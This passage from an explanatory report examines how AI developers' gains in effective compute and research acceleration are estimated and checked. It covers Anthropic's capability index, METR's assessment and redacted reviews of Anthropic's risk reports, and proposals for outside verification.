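The result also depends heavily on which models the regression includes. Applying the formula to the published coefficients for the 122 models from major developers gives a multiplier of 2.2, and the margin of error includes no progress. The multiplier is 1.7 for the smaller half of those models and about 50 for the larger half. Mertens and colleagues found a shared gain of 11x when they repeated the full analysis on difficult mathematics problems.

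The differences between developers were larger than the shared gain. Relative to a group of small developers, Microsoft's multiplier was about 60 and DeepSeek's was 2.3. Models from the same company also varied. After adjusting for compute, company and date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The company differences, which Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce", include high-quality data and the use of larger teacher models as well as better algorithms. If a company used a large model to train its small ones, its multiplier partly reflects compute that the regression does not count.

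At the frontier, most of the improvement came from more compute. The top score rose from 30 percent for Llama 2 70B to 85 percent for GPT-4.5, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. The regression predicts an even larger gain from that much additional compute. GPT-4.5 fell 1.3 units short of the prediction on the left-hand side of the equation, equivalent to using its compute about 45 times less efficiently than Llama 2 70B, after adjusting for company and date.

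Another explanation is that the compute figure is wrong. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If that estimate were ten times too high, the shortfall would shrink from 1.3 to about 0.5. They repeated their analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from this site and still found that compute mattered most at the frontier. This result supports the general conclusion, but not the exact share for GPT-4.5.

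| Estimate | Yardstick | What it holds constant | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Published perplexities | The kind of test: predicting text | About 3x a year |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Index of 38 benchmarks | The return to compute, k | About 6x a year, from 1x to 50x |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | MMLU-Pro | Training compute and developer; no reasoning models | 7.5x from early 2023 to late 2024 |

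### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

Developers can also build an index of this kind from their own tests. Anthropic introduced one in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, applies Epoch AI's method to roughly 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are internal. Few models have taken both the internal and the public tests, so the link between the two sets of tests is weak. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores.

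Anthropic uses the index to test whether its progress has accelerated. It takes each model's best score across different settings and keeps only the models that set a new company record. It then chooses one of these models as a breakpoint, fits one line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before.

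For Mythos Preview, the ratio of the slope after the breakpoint to the slope before it was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models served as the breakpoint. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but the later line covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the timing of a single release has a large effect. For example, a jump of 8 points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year, but if the same model were released a month later, the rate would be 32.

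A high ratio can also appear by chance. Ho and colleagues tried a similar test on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and they detected an acceleration in 38 percent of cases on average. They recommend the test for flagging possible changes that need further investigation. On real data, they estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast around April 2024, just under the factor of 2 they had set for detecting an acceleration. The false-alarm rate may be quite different for AECI, because one company's models have less random variation but also provide far fewer data points.

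The distance above the old trend is a steadier measure than the ratio. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Releasing it a month later would have reduced the gap by only 1.1 points. Opus 4.7, which came out shortly afterwards, was about 1.0 point above the line, within the normal range of error.

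Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did not change the slope ratio, because both scored lower than Mythos Preview and so set no record. On a reduced set of 11 evaluations, Anthropic scored Opus 4.7 at 154.1, Opus 4.8 at 155.5, and Mythos Preview at 158.3. Counting only record-setting models makes sense for tracking a company's best model, but it allows any number of ordinary releases to follow an unusual one without lowering the ratio.

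Claude Mythos 5 set a record in June 2026, scoring modestly higher than Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the new model was above the historical trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been, and concluded that progress was not accelerating further. If both models are about equally far above the trend, the pattern looks more like a single jump followed by progress at the old rate than a lasting shift to a faster rate.

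None of these figures measures effective compute. Converting AECI points to effective compute requires a value of k for that index, which the cards don't include. The slope also combines growth in physical compute with gains in efficiency, so a company can steepen it just by training a much larger model. With the central values from Ho and colleagues, normal progress over two months takes about 1.3 times as much training compute, plus the usual improvement in recipes. With that same improvement in recipes, doubling the slope over those two months would take about 2.2 times as much compute.

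Anthropic needed other evidence to decide whether AI had caused the bend, which mattered because its policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. It interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the models available at the time. It described this as its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details of the advance were sensitive. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of 2, because testing new ideas at scale also requires compute. Any such speedup would affect the scores of later models, not the score of Mythos Preview.

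## What outsiders can and cannot check

Suppose a developer announces that its new model has ten times the effective compute of its last one. Against a single baseline, the claim is a ratio:

X = (C_new × m_new) / (C_old × m_old)

C is a model's training compute and m is its recipe's compute multiplier. If the old model's recipe is the baseline, m_old is 1, and the tenfold gain might come from four times the compute and a multiplier of 2.5. Checking the claim requires establishing both numbers.

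### The evidence behind the number

| Evidence | What a checker could test with it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Both recipes | Whether the developer tuned the old one as well as the new one | The developer; everyone, for openly published recipes |
| Compute and loss of every ladder run | Whether the curve fits, and whether the developer left out any runs | The developer; sometimes everyone, for open experiments |
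| Held-out text and tokenizer | Whether test text leaked into training, or favours one recipe | The developer; Microsoft was able to use OpenAI's test set |
| Formula and fitted values | Whether the multiplier follows from the losses | The developer; Microsoft AI has published its formula |
| Compute of the final run | C_new | The developer; outsiders can estimate it |
| Loss of the final base model | Whether the small-run gain survived at full scale | The developer; everyone, for the models in OpenAI's series |
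| Post-training and tokens per answer | Whether a better score came from better training | The developer, and outsiders in part |

A developer could release some of this without giving away its methods. For two ladders of five models each, it could publish the compute and loss of all ten runs. Readers could then refit the curves and see how much the multiplier depends on the assumed irreducible loss. But they couldn't tell whether the developer had tuned the old recipe properly. In Xin's experiment, tuning the recipes separately erased most of the apparent gain, and the untuned losses alone would not have revealed the problem. To find it, an outsider would need both recipes and enough compute to rerun the small models.

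An evaluator inside the company could check the final losses without seeing either recipe. If the developer has kept the base models behind both products, the evaluator can score them on text the developer didn't choose and measure how far the loss has fallen. Both the company and the evaluator would still have to extrapolate to estimate how much extra compute the old recipe would have needed for the same fall.

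### One score, several explanations

Most outsiders have only the benchmark scores of the finished product. Even if they could convert a score into effective compute without error, they would get a single total:

total gain = growth in compute × pre-training multiplier × post-training multiplier

One equation can't determine three unknowns. The four imaginary companies below would all show the same 24-fold gain.

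| Company | Growth in compute | Pre-training multiplier | Post-training multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24x | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3x | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3x | 8 | 1 |
| D | 1.5x | 2 | 8 |

If an outsider learns that compute rose threefold, only B and C remain possible. To tell them apart, the outsider also needs the base model's loss and a baseline curve for the same text. B's base model would have 6 times the effective compute of its predecessor, and C's would have 24 times. The number of tokens each model may use per answer is a fourth unknown.

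Company A has found nothing new, so it will need many more chips to repeat its gain. Company C has a recipe that a rival could copy or steal, which would give the rival eight times as much effective compute from the chips it already owns.

A change in the pace of progress is just as ambiguous. In their central estimates, Ho and colleagues attribute a little under half of yearly progress on their index to compute, which grows about 4.5x a year, and the rest to better methods. The table applies their values to several rates of acceleration. The middle column assumes that methods keep improving at the old rate, and the last column assumes that compute keeps growing at its old rate.

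| Acceleration of the index | Compute growth that would explain it | Speed-up in methods that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 6.3x a year | 1.2x |
| 1.4x | 17x a year | 1.7x |
| 1.9x | 86x a year | 2.7x |
| 2.9x | 2,300x a year | 4.5x |

These values describe the industry, not any one company, and they are at least as uncertain as the conversion from index points to compute. Still, they show that somewhat larger training runs could easily explain a slight acceleration but hardly a doubling. All four rates in the first column are estimates that METR obtained for Anthropic.

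### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest outside look at a frontier developer's efficiency data is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of the change was due to AI doing research, and what might slow it down. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

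*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a summary of the data METR saw, which included much of what a check on effective compute would require. METR had historical figures on algorithmic efficiency and overall model strength, for both pre-training and reinforcement learning. It also had figures for training compute in many areas, benchmark scores for unreleased models with sample tasks, and data on how efficiently Anthropic used its hardware and training data. Headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code changes and spending on AI agents helped in judging what had caused any acceleration. METR also conducted about 15 interviews.

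METR's staff met often with two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believes to be the company's best-informed people on measuring acceleration. The two researchers also collected data and did some of the analysis. Their help presumably made the numbers much easier to interpret, but it meant METR was partly checking Anthropic's account using material that Anthropic's own staff had prepared. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. It also redacted the detailed description of the data, so the public can't tell whether METR saw individual ladder runs or only summary figures.

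METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In that measurement, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9x. Outsiders could not have detected this change from public releases, however accurately they tracked them. With released models alone, as thezvi notes, one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then continued at its old rate. METR's data included three newer internal models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

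The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of analysis method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4x. METR offers two possible reasons for the gap between 1.9x and 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4x is presumably the less reliable figure.

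Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x, and they limit the conclusion to well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, mentions some disagreement within the team.

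METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. The rough calculation above supports this for an acceleration of 1.9x, which would have required compute to grow about 86-fold a year. An acceleration of 1.4x would have required 17-fold growth, which is harder to rule out from outside, and an ordinary change in spending would be enough to explain 1.1x. METR could be more certain than an outsider because it had Anthropic's own figures.

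The acceleration therefore has to come from better methods of some kind, and METR guesses that about 80 percent of it was due to AI by October 2026. METR is substantially uncertain about this estimate and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. The direct evidence includes informal Slack polls and interviews. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, double what they reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR finds such reports hard to interpret. It saw no strong sign that a shortage of ideas, data or compute would stop further progress within a year, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

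### What the public has to take on trust

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it, and could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. According to thezvi, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and the published version centres on AECI and similar estimates. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

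METR says that much of the evidence redacted from its report had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers can't weigh that evidence themselves or compare it with other sources. METR concludes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explained the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought the company had made the right decision but said it was still assessing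 the pros and cons. He also promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The roadmap argument is strong for recipes and the results of particular experiments, but weaker for totals. If a company discloses only how much its pre-training efficiency rose in a year, rivals don't learn how to achieve the same gain. Estimates for the whole industry are also already published, and Anthropic used one of 2.8x a year in 2024. But even a total can help rivals. If a company disclosed that its efficiency had risen ten times as much in reinforcement learning as in pre-training, other companies would know where to put their researchers.

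METR gives reasons why its estimate could be too low or too high. It may be too low because AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world effects. It may also be too low if some growth rates have recently risen again, or if further automation of research is already speeding up progress. The estimate may be too high if METR has given too little weight to causes other than AI, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow and therefore a poor comparison. AECI also focuses on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and progress on messier work may be slower.

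In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam also argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear success or failure, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models succeeding at much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply. At an 80 percent success rate, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete grew far more slowly from June to October than those trends predicted. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released figures of the same detail and quality, so his essay doesn't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic. It is still a good reason to include METR's phrase "well-specified tasks" when describing the doubling.

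### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also checked Anthropic's published arguments against private evidence. In May 2026, it reviewed the part about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research, but METR found that the report did not adequately support this.

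Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It also noted that, in its own earlier research, people had found it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

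METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. By May, its own evaluations had suggested that Opus 4.6 could not carry out research in important fields, and there were no public reports of the model automating any such field. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

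The next risk report, from August, raised a problem closer to effective compute. In the public version, Anthropic called AI's effect on the pace of its research significant but less than a doubling. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

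Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its private estimate of 1.97. But that estimate can't be distinguished from 2 when METR's plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, and a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a figure well below 2. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

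*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting that threshold, based on the version of the policy that took effect in July. Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI and not to more compute or other inputs. An outsider with only benchmark scores can't judge the second condition. Cotra concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and she had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic had written in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

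### Checks that need no permission

Outsiders can retrain models using recipes that developers have published. Gundlach and colleagues did this with LSTMs and Transformers, and Patel and Han did it with public recipes from 2019 to 2025. Such experiments can show that a published improvement is real, or that most of it disappears once someone tunes the baseline. Outsiders cannot use them to check anything that companies keep secret, which probably includes the companies' most valuable multipliers. The experiments are also far smaller than frontier training runs, and the same change may have a quite different multiplier at frontier scale.

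If developers release their base models, anyone with enough hardware can also score those models on the same text, convert the losses to bits per byte and compare them. The text should be newer than all the training data, so that the models are less likely to have seen it. If one developer has released several sizes of an older model, all trained in the same way, an outsider can use their losses as a rough baseline curve and estimate how much compute that recipe would have needed to match a newer open model.

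Outsiders must still rely on the developer for the newer model's own training compute. They can count the parameters in the released files but not the training tokens. By the usual formula, a dense model with 70 billion parameters takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens and 8.4 × 10²⁴ on 20 trillion. If the developer used the higher amount but reported the lower one, its compute multiplier would look a third larger than it was. Outsiders also cannot tell from the files how much compute a larger teacher model contributed through distillation. They cannot do this check at all when a company keeps its base models private.

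Estimates of hardware can put a limit on training compute even for a closed model:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × time

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. In 90 days they could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the run lasted 60 to 120 days at 30 to 50 percent of peak speed, the total would be between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company may also have used many of the chips for experiments or for serving customers, which would lower the figure. A claim of 10²⁸ FLOP would be impossible on that hardware within 120 days, but claims of 2 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would both be plausible.

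Error in the estimate of training compute carries over to the estimate of efficiency. If hardware evidence suggests that training compute rose by between 2x and 6x, a 24x gain in effective compute could reflect an efficiency gain of 4x to 12x.

Other public signals are less closely tied to effective compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in 2026 to date. This acceleration partly reflects the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at 10 times, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company grew faster than before. Revenue can also rise for many reasons other than a better training recipe. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI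 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities of public models are also getting harder to measure.

Together, these checks can expose a badly wrong claim. Suppose a developer claims a tenfold rise in effective compute, including post-training, but its model scores only 0.1 points higher on the index that Ho and colleagues built. With any of the three values they found for the return to compute, a 0.1-point gain corresponds to a rise in effective compute of between 1.6x and 2.3x. The developer might still be right about a skill that the index barely covers, but it would have to name the skill. The checks would usually miss a claim of 4x that should have been 2x.

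### Incentives in both directions

If a rule requires safety tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a company with a low count can put off the tests. It can also put off the obligations and scrutiny that come with crossing a safety threshold. But a high count can impress investors, customers and job applicants. Anthropic faced both pressures in the autumn of 2026, when it was preparing what KSL called possibly the largest initial public offering ever.

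None of this is evidence that any developer has misreported its effective compute. Anthropic invited METR in and showed it a private report with a less definite estimate than the public one. When OpenAI published its perplexity series, its chief scientist, quoted by thezvi, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Both companies gave up some commercially useful secrecy.

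An incentive can also influence a result without the developer saying anything false, because the method leaves many choices open. For example, the two ways of counting an overtrained model can easily differ by a factor of two. If a company's new model comes out at 5x by one method and 2.5x by the other, the company's choice of method decides whether a 4x trigger applies. A developer would give up most of that freedom if it fixed its baseline, test text and method of counting before it trained the model, and an outsider could check whether it had kept to them.

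### Proposals for verification

METR's current arrangement at Anthropic goes beyond the eleven-week assessment. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can ask for redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may publicly explain what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

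These terms are much better for outsiders than a right to redact anything non-public. METR might be able to publish a single multiplier for a whole recipe, because that would not reveal the recipe's architecture, which would probably stay secret. METR would first have to treat effective compute as part of its work on risk and safety practices. So far, it is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

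Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that the team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and will leave some things unreviewed. His concern is fair for a general audit, but checking effective compute is a much narrower job. METR reached a view on Anthropic's overall pace with fewer than three full-time people, although it needed a lot of help from Anthropic's staff.

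OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can receive saved versions of models, source code, and training and evaluation data. These would include much of the evidence for a compute multiplier, but the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi says the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

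Under its terms, Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A developer could similarly attest to the compute used in its final run and to the completeness of its ladder results. Outsiders could then hold the company to a specific statement, though the attestation would not prove the figures.

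An independent body could keep a shared test set secret and run the base models itself, so that developers could not train on the text or choose a convenient tokenizer correction. It could also train a ladder of models with an open recipe and score them on the same text, then use that baseline to convert every company's loss to effective compute. But the ladder would probably stop far below frontier scale, so the conversion would still depend on a long extrapolation. The results would also leave out post-training, which thezvi reckons is at least half the picture.

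Requiring developers to report comparable information could fill some of these gaps. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Claims about effective compute are easier to standardise than claims about the danger of losing control of an AI system. A report could give the physical compute by the Frontier Model Forum's convention, name the baseline, describe the test text, list the compute and loss of each ladder run, and state how the developer counted overtraining and inference.

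OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a shared measure, and Altman has linked the proposal to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement by leading developers to establish standards and best practices. A law could instead require companies to file more sensitive figures confidentially with a regulator, which would address much of McCandlish's objection that publication helps rivals. thezvi supports a more immediate version, which he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which Congress could subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. The public would still have to trust someone else's interpretation of the evidence, but the developer would no longer decide who saw it.
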